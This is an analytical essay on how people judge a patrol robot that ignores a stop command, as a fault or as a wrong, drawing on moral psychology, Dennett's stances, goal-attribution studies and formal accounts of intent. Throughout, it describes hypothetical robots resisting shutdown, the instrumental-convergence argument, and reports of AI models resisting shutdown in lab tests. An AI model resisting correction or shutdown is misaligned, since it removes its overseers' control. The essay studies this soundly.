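# Robots that refuse to shut down: whether people see a wrong or a malfunction

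## What is being asked when a robot will not power down

Robots that work near people can usually be turned off with a button, a spoken command or a switch in an app. A shutdown refusal occurs when a robot stays on, or acts to stay on, after an authorised person has told it to power down. "Refusal" here describes only the robot's behaviour and does not imply that anything in the machine aimed at staying on. Onlookers may see the robot as a broken machine or as an agent that has done something wrong, and their judgment affects whom they complain to and whether they will work beside the robot again. How people make that judgment is a question for moral psychology, the study of how people judge acts and those who commit them, and for research on human-robot interaction.

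Suppose a wheeled patrol robot circles a warehouse at night, filming the aisles. At half past five the shift supervisor, who is authorized to stop it, presses the red stop button on its back. The robot keeps patrolling. She presses the button again, and the robot rolls to the end of the aisle and turns the corner as it does every night.

At least three explanations fit what she saw. The switch may have failed because a contact under the button has corroded, so no signal reaches the controller. Or the robot may have conflicting instructions and follow the wrong one. For example, the site manager may have told it last week to finish every round it starts, and the software may rank that order above the stop command from the button. Or the robot may have a goal that staying on serves. If its software picks whichever actions add most to the total metres patrolled, it will keep the motors running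 despite the press, because a robot that is off adds none.

From the aisle, these cases look the same. An observer may believe that something in the robot failed (a fault reading) or that the robot stayed on because it aimed at something (an intention reading). The corroded contact clearly fits the fault reading, and the metre-counting software clearly fits the intention reading. The instruction conflict is harder to classify. The robot did aim to finish the round, but staying on had no value in itself, and many people would attribute the problem to whoever set the priorities. Tests can sometimes distinguish a goal from a fault, but a supervisor at the end of a night shift has not run any.

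### Bad, wrong, blameworthy, defective

Psychologists have often lumped together judgements that the supervisor could keep apart. The psychologist Bertram Malle, in *Moral Judgments* (2021), a review of the field, lists studies that asked how bad a behaviour was, whether it was wrong, whether it was permissible or how much blame the agent deserved, all under the one name of moral judgement. For a robot that will not power down, four judgements need separate treatment:

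- The outcome is bad. A visitor has a bruised foot, say, or the battery is flat when the next shift needs it.
- The act is wrong: it broke a norm, in this case that a patrol robot stops when an authorised person tells it to.
- The robot is to blame, meaning that it deserves criticism for the act.
- The machine is defective. It falls short of what its owners could reasonably expect from a product of that kind.

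The division between outcome, act and agent comes from *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014). People evaluate events, call actions wrong and blame persons, and only blame has to be justified. A speaker can say that something is just wrong without giving a reason, but listeners would not accept "He deserves blame, but I can't tell you why." The scheme concerns people and has no counterpart to defectiveness.

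A person can hold some of these judgements without the others. Suppose the robot with the corroded contact runs over a visitor's foot. The outcome is bad and the machine is defective, yet few would say that the robot acted wrongly, and any blame will probably go to whoever skipped the inspection. Now suppose the metre-counting robot makes its extra round in an empty building, where it harms nobody. Someone who believes that the robot registered the order and carried on may still call the act wrong, but she may not blame the robot because she thinks a machine is not the sort of thing that deserves criticism. People also separate wrongness from blame when they judge other people. Malle and colleagues quote a participant in an earlier study who had a moral objection to a sexual practice but said that she did not blame the people who engaged in it.

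Defectiveness needs the most care, because in everyday speech "it's broken" and "it did that on purpose" are opposites. No part of the metre-counting robot has failed, but the supervisor can still call it defective because of its goal, since nobody should sell a patrol robot that puts distance covered above an order to stop. An engineer who wants a corrigible machine, one that lets its operators correct it or shut it down and does not work against them, would agree with her. The supervisor could not give this answer on a questionnaire scale that runs from "malfunction" to "wrongdoing". *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), an interview study, offers a little evidence that people think in this mixed way. It suggests that the morality people perceive in AI may lie somewhere between the functional and the moral, but a single analyst interpreted the answers of a small convenience sample, so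 this is only a lead to follow up.

It is disputed how clearly people distinguish wrongness from related judgments. Malle cites work by O'Hara and colleagues and by Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal in which ratings of "wrong", "forbidden" or "impermissible", and "blame" were similar. He suspects this was because of the method, since participants rated acts that someone had already performed and used graded scales even for permissibility, which people tend to treat as a yes-or-no matter. This is a fair defence of the distinction between wrongness and permissibility. It is a weaker defence of the distinction between wrongness and blame, for which experiments that vary intention and harm separately provide better evidence.

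### Three ways to predict what the robot will do

Seeing intention in a robot's refusal depends on treating the robot as something with aims. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a standard account of what that involves in *Intentional Systems* (1971). Using a chess computer as his example, he distinguished three strategies, or stances, for predicting a thing's behaviour. The stances also apply to the patrol robot, and each gives its own prediction.

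A person taking the physical stance predicts what an object will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. If the supervisor thinks about corroded metal, she will expect that pressing harder might help and that cutting the battery cable certainly will. Dennett observed that people generally reserve this stance for breakdowns, and it is the only one from which anyone can predict a malfunction, except in machines designed to fail.

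Someone taking the design stance ignores the condition of the parts and assumes that each works as designed. If they have read the robot's priority list, they can predict that it will finish the round, return to its dock and stop there, because the manager's order then no longer applies.

A person who takes the intentional stance ascribes information and goals to the system, assumes that it is rational, and works out its best move. If the supervisor ascribes to the robot the information that the button ends the patrol and the goal of covering more metres, she now expects it to keep its back away from her. An engineer could in principle make the same forecast from the code, but the supervisor does not have the code. Dennett's case for the intentional stance rests on situations like hers, where a machine is too complex to predict in any other way.

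On his account, a person who takes the intentional stance claims only that ascribing beliefs and desires to the machine helps to explain and predict what it does, not that the machine really has them. The same person can take the intentional stance as the machine's opponent, the design stance as its redesigner and the physical stance as its repairman without contradicting herself. He added that people treat computers in this way whatever their "position or lack of position in the community of moral agents". So a supervisor who says that the robot wants to finish its round is making a prediction, not an accusation. An intention reading goes further, since it is a belief about why the robot in fact stayed on, and blame goes further still.

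Dennett also wrote in the paper that when a prediction from the intentional stance fails, people first revise what they think the other party knows (he must not have heard) and only then doubt his rationality. The supervisor's second press fits that pattern. Dennett also imagined creatures on a distant planet, and wrote that we cannot suppose they normally desire their own destruction. An observer who applies this default to a robot needs little else to conclude that it wants to stay on. The default is much less secure for a patrol robot. Dennett was entitled to guess at the creatures' goals because natural selection had shaped them, and nothing comparable has shaped the robot.

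### From event to blame

Malle and colleagues call their theory the Path Model of Blame because it describes a forked path that an observer normally follows.

1. Event. The observer notices that something has violated a norm. The robot is still moving after the stop order.
2. Cause. She considers whether an agent, meaning a person or a group, brought this about. If no agent did, she may be angry or worried, but she has nobody to blame.
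3. Intentionality. If an agent did cause the event, she judges whether it did so intentionally. In ordinary use, according to the theory, the concept has five components: desire, belief, intention, skill and awareness.
4. If intentional, reasons. Blame is slight where the agent's reasons justify the act and greatest where they do not.
5. If unintentional, obligation and capacity. She considers whether the agent should have prevented the event, and whether it could have, which covers both foreseeing the event and being physically able to stop it. Blame follows only if she accepts both.

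In the causal step, an agent is open to blame only if the norm applies to it because of its role or identity, and if it can understand and remember norms and adjust its behaviour to them. A patrol robot has the role, but observers can disagree about whether it has these abilities. Those who think it does not will look for a human to blame.

With the corroded contact, the search for someone to blame probably ends at the maintenance contractor, who could and should have tested the button. Seeing the refusal as a malfunction therefore tends to shift blame away from the robot, but doesn't necessarily remove it. With the instruction conflict, the obvious candidate is the manager who gave a standing order without making an exception for the stop button. But someone who grants the robot agency might think it could and should have flagged the conflict, and so might partly blame it for an event it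 did not intend. With the metre-counting goal, the observer considers the robot's reasons for ignoring the button, and a higher metre count is a poor one. If the robot had ignored the button just as intentionally to lead a cleaner out of a smoke-filled aisle, it would draw little or no blame.

Malle and colleagues present the sequence as a default, so an observer who already has some of the information need not go through every step. In support, they cite other researchers' studies of parts of the model and their own laboratory's first tests of the whole. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, converts the model's factors into yes-or-no questions for estimating legal fault in cases that involve generative AI.

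The main objection to the theory concerns the direction in which people reach a judgment of blame. *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, Spellman's published response to the theory, argued that blaming may be a back-and-forth process, which depends on thoughts about what might have happened instead. In an older and more pessimistic model by the psychologist Mark Alicke, a spontaneous negative reaction comes first and colours what the observer then concludes about cause and mind. Malle considers the evidence for Alicke's model indirect, since the experiments rarely measured the early reaction itself. If Alicke is right, a warehouse supervisor with a bruised foot may see an intention in the robot partly because she is already angry, and the state of the switch will have little effect on her judgment.

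### Why wrongness and blame come apart

Fiery Cushman's *Crime and punishment* (2008) opens with two drunk drivers who leave a bar in Massachusetts and lose control on the snow. One hits a tree and can expect a $250 fine, while the other kills a girl and faces at least two and a half years in prison. The two men seem to have behaved equally wrongly, yet the law treats them very differently. Cushman's experiments tested whether judgments of wrongness and blame rely on different information.

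Participants read short stories in eight settings. In one, Jenny is welding in a sculpture class while her partner holds the metal. Different versions of the story covered every combination of whether she believed the heat would burn her partner, whether she wanted it to, and whether it did. Participants used seven-point scales to rate either how wrong her behaviour was or how much blame she deserved. A second experiment used the same stories with questions about permissibility and punishment. Each question went to 160 people. The table gives the share of the variability in average ratings that each factor explained.

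| Judgement | Agent believed harm would follow | Agent wanted harm | Harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Judgements of wrongness depended on the agent's state of mind and hardly at all on the result. Judgements of blame also depended on state of mind, with belief still the largest factor, but the result counted about seven times as much as it did for wrongness. *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026) still summarises the wrongness finding similarly. The pattern suggests that two people who agree entirely about why the patrol robot stayed on might agree that it acted wrongly but disagree about blame once someone gets hurt.

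Belief also mattered more than desire. In Cushman's example, a host who serves a cake he believes is poisonous does wrong even if he wishes his guest no harm, while a host who only hopes the cake is poisonous, without believing it, does not. By the same reasoning, whether the robot had registered the order and the person in its way would matter more than whether it "wanted" to keep running.

In a third experiment, the partner always got burned, but in half of the stories Jenny's welding was not the cause, because the partner let go in time and then picked up a different piece of hot metal. Whether Jenny caused the burn explained 56% of the variability in blame but only 6% in wrongness. Strangely, people who tried and failed to do harm received less blame when something else caused the same harm than when the victim was unharmed. Cushman proposes that two processes compete. In one, people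 start from a harm and look for whoever caused it; in the other, they start from an act and consider the agent's mental state. When people find that something else caused the harm, they clear the agent of causing it and also drop some of the blame they would have assigned for the bad intention.

All of this comes from stories about people who might injure other people. The beliefs and desires in those stories are about harm, whereas a robot that refuses to shut down breaks a norm of compliance and often injures nobody. It is reasonable to expect that judgments of wrongness will also depend on perceived intention in the robot's case, and blame on both intention and damage, but this is an extrapolation.

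### How much direct evidence there is

No published experiment appears to have varied the apparent cause of a robot's refusal to shut down and then asked people whether the refusal was a wrong or a malfunction. Relevant work is scattered across robotics, psychology and law, so such a study may exist. For now, any claim about the patrol robot has to rely on related cases.

The closest studies of judgement concern robots and AI systems that cause harm. In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), ratings of wrongness and blame, for robots as for humans, depended mainly on whether the agent knew it would cause harm. This is close to the contrast between intention and malfunction, but the stories concerned knowledge of a harm and involved no order to stop. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes an AI system that hacked bank accounts after its user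 told it to make money. Participants blamed the system more than the user, but the first experiment used only one version of the story, so it cannot show how much of that blame came from the system's apparent choice of means. Perceived autonomy also seems to matter. *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025) reports an experiment by Furlough and colleagues in which a robot described as autonomous drew almost as much blame as a human, and a non-autonomous one drew about as much as environmental factors. It also reports a study with the opposite pattern, in which people assigned more responsibility to partners who seemed to have less agency.

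In *When Robots Say No* (2025), participants rated a robot's responses to a supervisor's order to lift a crate above its rated capacity. That robot declines to start a task for safety reasons, and the supervisor can still switch it off. The patrol robot, by contrast, continues a task and removes the option of switching it off.

Experiments on switching robots off are the closest in subject to this question, but the few that *It was Tragic* (2025) reviews mostly measure people's willingness to press the switch. Participants hesitated more over an intelligent and agreeable robot, for instance, and tended to leave a robot on if it protested. They were deciding whether to switch the robot off, whereas the supervisor has already decided and must make sense of a robot that keeps running.

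The last body of work is about how people explain what robots do. Martini, Gonzalez and Wiese (2016), in *Seeing Minds in Others*, describe an earlier experiment in which people followed a robot's gaze more readily when they believed its eye movements represented human behaviour than when they believed them pre-programmed. This is good evidence that what people believe causes a movement can alter how they respond to it. But Schellen and Wykowska (2019), in *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots*, complained that the field had no reliable, shared way to tell when a person has adopted the intentional stance, which makes its experiments hard to compare. Following a robot's gaze is also very different from judging that the robot did wrong.

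## How wanting an outcome differs from producing it

The patrol robot keeps moving after the supervisor presses its stop button, whether the contact under the button has corroded or the robot's software counts the metres it travels. The two cases differ in what the robot would do if its circumstances changed, and the supervisor can find out some of this by changing them.

### When something blocks the usual route

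The psychologist Fritz Heider took equifinality, the ability to reach the same end by different means, as the main sign of a goal. As *Attribution of Selfhood Based on Simple Behavioral Cues* (Pohl, Nikolovska and colleagues, 2026) summarises his view, people see an action as intentional when the agent seems flexible in how it reaches its goal, and as motivated when the agent persists. An agent that wants an outcome will therefore try another route when one is blocked, while a mechanism that merely produces the outcome will carry on as before or stop.

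A marble released anywhere on the rim of a bowl rolls to the bottom, which looks like persistence. If a ridge of clay lies across its path, a slow marble stops behind the ridge because it would have to go uphill to get past, whereas an ant that wanted sugar at the bottom would climb over.

The supervisor could try something similar by shutting a fire door across the robot's route. A robot with a corroded contact and normal software might wait at the door. The metre-counting robot gains nothing by waiting, so it should turn round and lap the aisles still open. But a detour isn't strong evidence of a goal, because designers of patrol robots plan for closed doors, and a detour routine works just as well when the stop button is broken. A change of means is better evidence when nobody is likely to have prepared the robot for that obstacle. The change also has to serve the outcome in question.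 Driving round a door suggests that the robot aims to cover ground, but to learn whether it aims to stay on, the supervisor has to block one of its ways of staying on.

The test can also fail to detect a goal the robot has. If the software can ignore a signal but cannot move the robot away from a hand, the robot will look like a mechanism as soon as someone uses a control it cannot ignore.

People see agency on much weaker evidence. Pohl and colleagues showed 80 people films of two small wheeled robots, plain boxes without faces, which a person steered by remote control among white cubes. One robot always stopped in the gap between two adjacent cubes, while the other stopped beside various other cubes. Viewers rated the first robot higher on agency. They also rated it higher on learning from experience and every other behavioural trait in the questionnaire except speed, although the researchers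 had meant to vary only where the robots stopped. Neither robot met a blocked route, so viewers had a weaker cue than Heider's.

By contrast, viewers in another experiment in the series rated a robot that drove into a cube and kept pushing it lower on agency and intelligence than one that stopped on contact. A patrol robot that ignores a button press and keeps moving may likewise seem mindless to people, although nobody had ordered the robots in the films to stop.

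### Whether the circumstances call for the action

A detour is weak evidence of a goal unless something made the detour necessary. The developmental psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely built their account of goal attribution (taking behaviour to be aimed at an outcome) on this idea. According to their 1998 paper, *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, an observer relates an action to the state it leads to and to the constraints of the situation. The state counts as the action's goal, and so explains the action, only if the action is the most justifiable way of reaching it that the constraints allow. They call this the principle of rational action.

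*Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) adds a quick check of whether an action is a means to a goal. We can ask whether we would expect the action when it isn't needed for the goal. Pulling a cork is a means of getting the wine, so we would not expect anyone to uncork an empty bottle, or a full one when all the glasses already have wine.

The best-known experiment behind the account is a habituation study of infants, reported in 1995 by Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*. In a habituation study, infants watch the same scene repeatedly and then see altered versions, and longer looking suggests that a version did not fit what they expected. In this one, a small circle repeatedly reached a large one by jumping over an obstacle. The researchers then removed the obstacle. Infants looked longer when the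 small circle made its familiar jump than when it took a new, straight path. If they had only been tracking how the circle moved, the straight path should have surprised them more. Other infants had first seen the obstacle standing behind the small circle, so that the jump was pointless from the start, and they did not show this pattern.

A later experiment separated efficiency from repetition. Hernik and Southgate (2012), in *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, showed nine-month-olds a red block that went round a wall four times to reach the only object on the screen. The object then moved to the other side and a new one took its place. Infants looked for 10.8 seconds on average when the block went to the new object and 7.4 seconds when it went to the old one, which suggests that they expected it to keep its goal. A second group saw the block follow the same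 curved paths with no wall in the way, and a third saw a wall too short to justify the detour. Neither group looked reliably longer at the change of target, so four visits to the same object did not establish a goal unless the detour was necessary. There were only sixteen infants in each group, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the contrast matches the earlier results.

Staying on is also a difficult goal to recognize because it has no visible end point. The supervisor never sees the robot reach "still running" as she might see one circle reach another. Csibra describes a similar case, an animation in which a large ball chased a small one off the screen without catching it. The large ball went around a pair of barriers because the space between them was too narrow. After the researchers widened the space, twelve-month-olds looked longer if the large ball still took the detour.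 They had apparently worked out a goal they had never seen achieved.

Infants watching shapes are very different from adults judging machines, and none of these shapes disobeyed anyone. The supervisor can still use the control groups' method. If the robot turns its back away as she reaches for the button, she should check whether it also turns when nobody is reaching.

### A worked example

She can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much each observation should change her mind. She starts with the odds between two explanations and multiplies them by how many times more likely the observation is under one explanation than under the other. All the probabilities below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real robot.

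Suppose she starts with a 5% probability that the robot has a goal that staying on would serve, and a 95% probability that it has a fault. She presses the button and the robot stays on. A goal and a fault would each produce exactly this result, so it is equally likely under both, and the odds of a goal stay at 1 to 19. If she now decides that the robot is defying her, she is relying on something other than its refusal.

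Next she sends the stop command from her phone, which works through a separate receiver and relay. It fails too. A robot with a goal would probably disregard this command as well (probability 0.8), but if the problem is a corroded contact under the button, an independent control should fail on the same night only by coincidence (0.05). The second failure is therefore 16 times as likely if the robot has a goal, so the odds that it has one become 16 to 19, a probability of about 46%.

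Finally, she walks behind the robot to hold the button down, which cuts the motor current directly. The robot turns so that its body is between her and the button. A robot with a goal might do this, or it might drive off instead, so the probability of the turn is 0.5 if the robot has a goal. A fault would have to swing the robot round at the right moment, so the probability is only 0.005 if the robot is faulty. The odds of a goal against a fault therefore rise a hundredfold, to 1,600 to 19.

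| Observation | Probability if the robot has a goal | Probability if something failed | Probability of a goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays on after one press | equal | equal | 5% |
| Second, independent control also fails | 0.8 | 0.05 | 46% |
| Moves between her and the button | 0.5 | 0.005 | 99% |

The second step depends heavily on the assumption that the two controls fail independently. Suppose that the button and the phone both send their signals through one circuit board, and that half of the faults that could disable the button are on that board. A fault on the board always disables both controls, while any other fault leaves a 5% chance that the phone also fails by coincidence. The probability of a second failure, given a fault, is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525. The second failure is now only about 1.5 times as likely if the robot has a goal as it is if the robot has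 a fault, so the probability of a goal rises from 5% to about 7%. After the robot turns, that probability reaches 89% instead of 99%. If every fault that could disable the button were on the shared board, the second failure would be slight evidence for a fault.

The last step also has a weak point. This robot films the aisles, and its software may well turn the camera towards anyone who comes close, which would turn its back away from her every time she approached. If so, the turn would be about as likely with a broken switch as with a goal, and she would be back at 46%. She could check by walking up to the robot with her hands in her pockets and seeing whether it still turns.

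A calculation with only two explanations also leaves out the instruction conflict, in which the robot follows the manager's order to finish the round. Suppose she gives that explanation a starting probability of 10%, taken from the fault's share, and assumes that such a robot would ignore the phone as often as one with a goal. After the second control fails, the instruction conflict is the most likely explanation at about 49%, followed by a fault at 26% and a goal at 25%. The failure of both controls is good evidence against a simple broken switch, but it does not show that the robot values anything it would gain by staying on.

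### Staying on as an end or as a means

For the metre-counting robot, staying on is only a means of adding metres. If another robot's program added a point for every hour it had power, whatever it did with the time, staying on would itself be the goal. Both robots might turn away from the supervisor's hand in the same way.

In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) illustrate the ambiguity with the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her choice doesn't show whether she likes vegetables better or dislikes them and eats them for her health. An assistant that wants to please her needs to know which is true, because in the second case it should look for a healthier ice cream.

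To test whether a robot is resisting shutdown only to complete a task, a supervisor can remove the task and see whether the resistance stops. If the robot was only finishing its round, cancelling the round should be enough. But the supervisor has to remove the right task. Cancelling the round leaves the metre-counting robot with as many metres to gain as before, so it will keep resisting and may look as if it wants to stay on for its own sake. An engineer would have to set the value of a metre to zero. If the robot still resists after one task is cancelled, that shows only that this task was not the whole reason. If the resistance ends with the task, that is stronger evidence that the task was the reason, provided the engineer changed nothing else at the same time.

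A robot therefore does not need an attachment to survival to resist shutdown. According to a well-known argument in AI safety, most goals would lead to resistance. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) presents the argument as starting from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that some intermediate aims raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals. Self-preservation is one of these aims, so agents with very different goals are likely to avoid shutdown.

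Thorstad thinks the argument needs more premises. An agent may have several goals, and one of them may be to respect what people want. Staying on can serve one goal and damage another, so we can't infer what the agent will do until we know its goals and how it weighs them. He is criticising arguments about existential catastrophe, but the point applies equally in a warehouse. A robot that values metres and also values obeying stop orders may stop. So the supervisor should not raise her 5% much just because staying on would be useful to the robot. Thorstad also argues that some AI models resisted in laboratory tests because they were pursuing a task that researchers had set them.

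Training can also turn a means into an end. People who choose between two courses of action often favour the one that seems likely to bring more reward later. Marklund and colleagues show that a common way of learning a reward function from such choices can assign reward to a state that only leads to it. In their smallest example, an agent loses one point passing through a stage on the way to a large prize, then waits a long time before it can try again. If the learned reward gives that stage even a small share of the prize, the best policy under that reward is to stay there for ever, losing a point at every step. The researchers prove that the method can misassign reward in this way under fairly general conditions. They prove the disastrous result only for the small example, but expect it to arise more widely. By extrapolation, if people who train patrol robots prefer clips that end with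 the robot charged and running, the robot might learn to value being charged and running.

### Two formal accounts

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, replace the supervisor's guesses with a calculation. They turn two of Dennett's stances, the physical and the intentional, into two families of models. A device model is a rule from inputs to outputs, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right". An agent model names something to maximise and derives the actions from it, with some allowance for mistakes. The method works out how probable the observed behaviour is on average across the agent models (call this G) and across the device models (D). With equal starting odds, Bayes' rule gives

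P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D).

One test compared device models and agent models of a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device models reacted only to the triangle's last move and whatever was in front of it, while the agent models each aimed at one of the balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds in favour of an agent were more than 900 to 1. The agent explanation also fitted better when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough. The device explanation fitted better when the triangle ran in circles or followed the walls, although an onlooker might have said that the wall-following triangle wanted to avoid the walls. The result also depended on which goals the model allowed. When a triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then changed course for the green one, the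 agent explanation fitted better only if the model allowed for a change of mind.

So the probability depends on the observer, as Orseau and colleagues stress. An observer who has never thought of total distance as something a robot might pursue will find that every goal she tries fits the behaviour poorly, and she may conclude that the robot is faulty. Their "device" category also includes machines in perfect order, such as a working wall-following robot. They did not test whether people's own judgements match the calculation.

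*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) addresses a different question, which outcomes an agent intends. On its basic definition, an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had that action guaranteed the outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would have had no reason to light the fire if he were going to get it anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still have lit the fire even if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. This test is close to Csibra's check with the empty bottle, but it applies to each outcome separately. The full definition also covers agents who act for several reasons at once, none of which would be enough alone.

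The patrol robot turns away from the hand when it could stand still. Suppose an engineer disconnects the button, so that the robot will stay on in either case. If standing still is now just as good for the robot as turning away, then by the definition it intended to stay on, whether as an end or as a means. Ward and colleagues also count the resistance as intended in a similar case, where a coffee-fetching robot resists being switched off because it has to be running to fetch the coffee. To tell whether staying on was an end or a means, the engineer has to guarantee the outcome that staying on might serve. If the metres will be credited whatever the robot does, a robot that values only metres has no reason left to avoid shutdown, but one that values its running hours does.

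In the instruction conflict, the robot may or may not intend to finish its round. It does if it ranks the manager's order first and would stop if another robot finished the round for it. If its software blocks every stop command until the round ends, whatever else happens, the robot has no such intention because it doesn't adapt to anything.

Because a machine's beliefs and values are hard to read, Ward and colleagues also offer a definition based on behaviour, in which the observer fixes an outcome and sees whether the system changes what it does. They prove that the two definitions agree if the system always takes the best available action under any change to its environment, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Their clearest example is a program trained to play a video game, which runs to the end of each level, where the coin usually is. When researchers placed the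 coin right in front of the program, it still ran to the end, so it had not been running there to get the coin.

The weakness of the behavioural version is that a guarantee can give the system new information. GPT-4, a language model, translated French instructions for making an explosive, but declined when the user said they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the definition implies that the model intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest instead that the added sentence may have alerted the model to what the text was about, or changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. An engineer who tells a robot that its metres are safe could face the same problem.

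The definition also leaves out foreseen harm, which people care about when they judge. If the robot foresees that it will run over a visitor's foot and keeps going for the sake of the metres, it did not intend the injury, any more than Bob intended to destroy the car. But in Cushman's experiments, ratings of wrongness depended more on whether the person believed harm would follow than on whether they wanted it. Someone who thought the robot saw the foot would probably still think it acted wrongly, even if it was found not to have intended to hurt anyone.

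### Whether a goal needs a mind

A critic could accept all of these results and still deny that the robot wants anything, because a program with no mental life could show the pattern of behaviour that the tests detect. Researchers who use such definitions largely concede this. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) defines agents in a related way, as systems that would adapt if they were aware that their decisions affected the world differently. It calls this kind of agency functional rather than phenomenal, meaning that it concerns what a system does, not whether it experiences anything. Ward and colleagues also distinguish their notion of intent from intentional mental states, and admit that the behavioural version may ascribe intent to a very broad range of systems.

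Csibra and Gergely illustrate the difference with the old joke about why the chicken crossed the road. The answer "To get to the other side" mentions only the road and where the chicken ends up, while "It wanted to be on the other side" attributes a desire to the chicken. They think infants start with explanations of the first kind and only later explain actions by mental states, though they grant that looking times cannot rule out that infants do this earlier.

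On Dennett's view, the second kind of explanation is justified by what it predicts. Suppose an engineer sticks a red button with no wires on the robot's side, and the robot shields it from her hand. Guarding a dummy button does nothing to keep the robot on, so the robot's goal and the facts together cannot explain the behaviour. Saying that the robot mistakes the dummy for a stop button can explain it, and also suggests that the robot will stop shielding the button once it has the wiring diagram. Csibra and Gergely make the same two points about people. Ascribing beliefs lets an observer understand someone who is mistaken, and lets her influence them by telling them things instead of getting in their way. If the supervisor's talk of wanting is only a way of predicting, as Dennett held, the critic is asking about something she never asserted.

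This is a good defence of the supervisor's way of talking, but it does not settle whether she may blame the robot. Dennett was willing to take the intentional stance towards a thermostat, but nobody blames a thermostat. In Malle and colleagues' theory, only an agent that can understand norms can be blamed. A robot could turn away from every hand in the warehouse, and guard every dummy button, without understanding that the supervisor was entitled to switch it off.

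## How people explain robot behaviour when the cause is hidden

Few people who see a robot misbehave will test for the cause, by cancelling its tasks or attaching a dummy button, before they form an opinion. They explain its behaviour from what they saw and what they already believe about robots. Researchers have studied these explanations through questionnaires and through live encounters with a robot that did something it should not have done. The questionnaires give more exact numbers, but mostly about robots doing ordinary tasks. The live encounters are closer to the warehouse supervisor's situation.

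### Ratings of pictured robots

Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017), in *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, compared how people explain the same behaviour in a person and in a robot. Ninety university students saw eight pictures, each with a one-line description, of a character called Ellis in a kitchen, doing things such as mopping the floor, making a fantastic cake, burning a cake, breaking a glass and lying about having cooked the dinner. Ellis was a person for 47 of the students and a humanoid robot for the other 43. The students rated on seven-point scales how intentional each behaviour was, how far Ellis controlled it, and how plausible various causes were, including a conscious goal and an uncontrollable event.

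Students rated the behaviour of the two versions of Ellis as almost equally intentional, at 4.14 for the person and 4.16 for the robot, though they thought the robot had slightly less control. These averages combine good and bad behaviours, and ignoring a stop button is bad. Students rated the good behaviours as more intentional in the person, at 5.40 against 5.00 for the robot. Thellman and colleagues contradict themselves on the bad ones, reporting in their results that three of the four seemed less intentional when the robot did them, but in their discussion that three of the four seemed more intentional. The averages support the discussion. If all eight behaviours averaged 4.16 for the robot and the four good ones averaged 5.00, the bad ones must have averaged about 3.3, against about 2.9 for the person. However, the difference across all four bad behaviours was small enough to be due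 to chance.

Students rated a conscious goal as a more plausible cause when the robot burned the cake than when the person did (2.3 out of 7, against 1.4). Thellman and colleagues suggest that people may see humanoid robots as more malevolent than humans. A more mundane explanation is that people don't expect machines to be clumsy, so when a robot breaks a glass they wonder whether somebody programmed it to. The robot's rating was still low, and on the whole the students did not think it had burned the cake on purpose.

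The experiment shows that people readily explain robot behaviour in terms of intentions, but not that they prefer these explanations to ones based on faults. The descriptions themselves largely suggested intention, since lying is by definition deliberate, and the seven causes offered to participants did not include a malfunction.

Thellman and colleagues also report "excellent" agreement about how intentional the behaviour was, at 0.97 for the robot and 0.99 for the person, where 1 is perfect. These figures measure the reliability of ratings averaged across more than forty people. For single raters, the standard conversion gives between 0.4 and 0.5 for the robot and around 0.7 for the person. Two people who watch the same robot may therefore disagree quite often about what it intended, and more often than they would about a human being.

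Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, showed 106 Italian speakers 34 short stories about the humanoid robot iCub, each told in three photographs. For each story, participants moved a slider between a mechanical explanation, which might mention calibration, and a mental one, which might mention curiosity. The researchers scored the answers from 0 (fully mechanical) to 100 (fully mental).

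The overall mean was 40.73, a slight lean towards mechanical explanations, but the means for individual stories ranged from 10.07 to 78.16. Of the 89 participants who had no familiarity with robots, 62 leaned towards mechanical explanations on average and 27 towards mental ones. Age, gender and education did not predict which way a person leaned, and neither did scores on two tests of skill at inferring other people's mental states. Almost everyone did well on those tests, though, so a link would have been hard to detect.

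An average near the middle of the slider can come from answers near both ends. One story averaged 50.28 with a standard deviation of 41.71. The standard deviation cannot go much above 50 on a scale of this length, so most participants must have pushed the slider well towards one end or the other. One possible reason, which Marchesi and colleagues mention, is that people have plenty of words for mindless things and for intentional agents but few for anything in between.

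People may also favour mental explanations more when a story shows the robot with one person. Eight of the nine stories with published scores averaging above 50 were of this kind. Stories that showed iCub with one person averaged 54, while those that showed no person, or only an arm, averaged 35. Marchesi and colleagues concluded that the presence of other people made no difference, but they tested whether people's answers to such stories were correlated, not whether the averages differed. The evidence is still weak, because the stories differed in many other ways and the two that showed two people scored only 33 and 24.

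The slider has a serious drawback for studying shutdown refusal, because its mechanical end covers both faults and normal operation. Marchesi and colleagues count both malfunction and calibration as mechanical causes. An observer who thinks the patrol robot has a broken switch would put the slider in the same place as one who thinks it is following the manager's order to finish the round, though the two observers would complain to different people.

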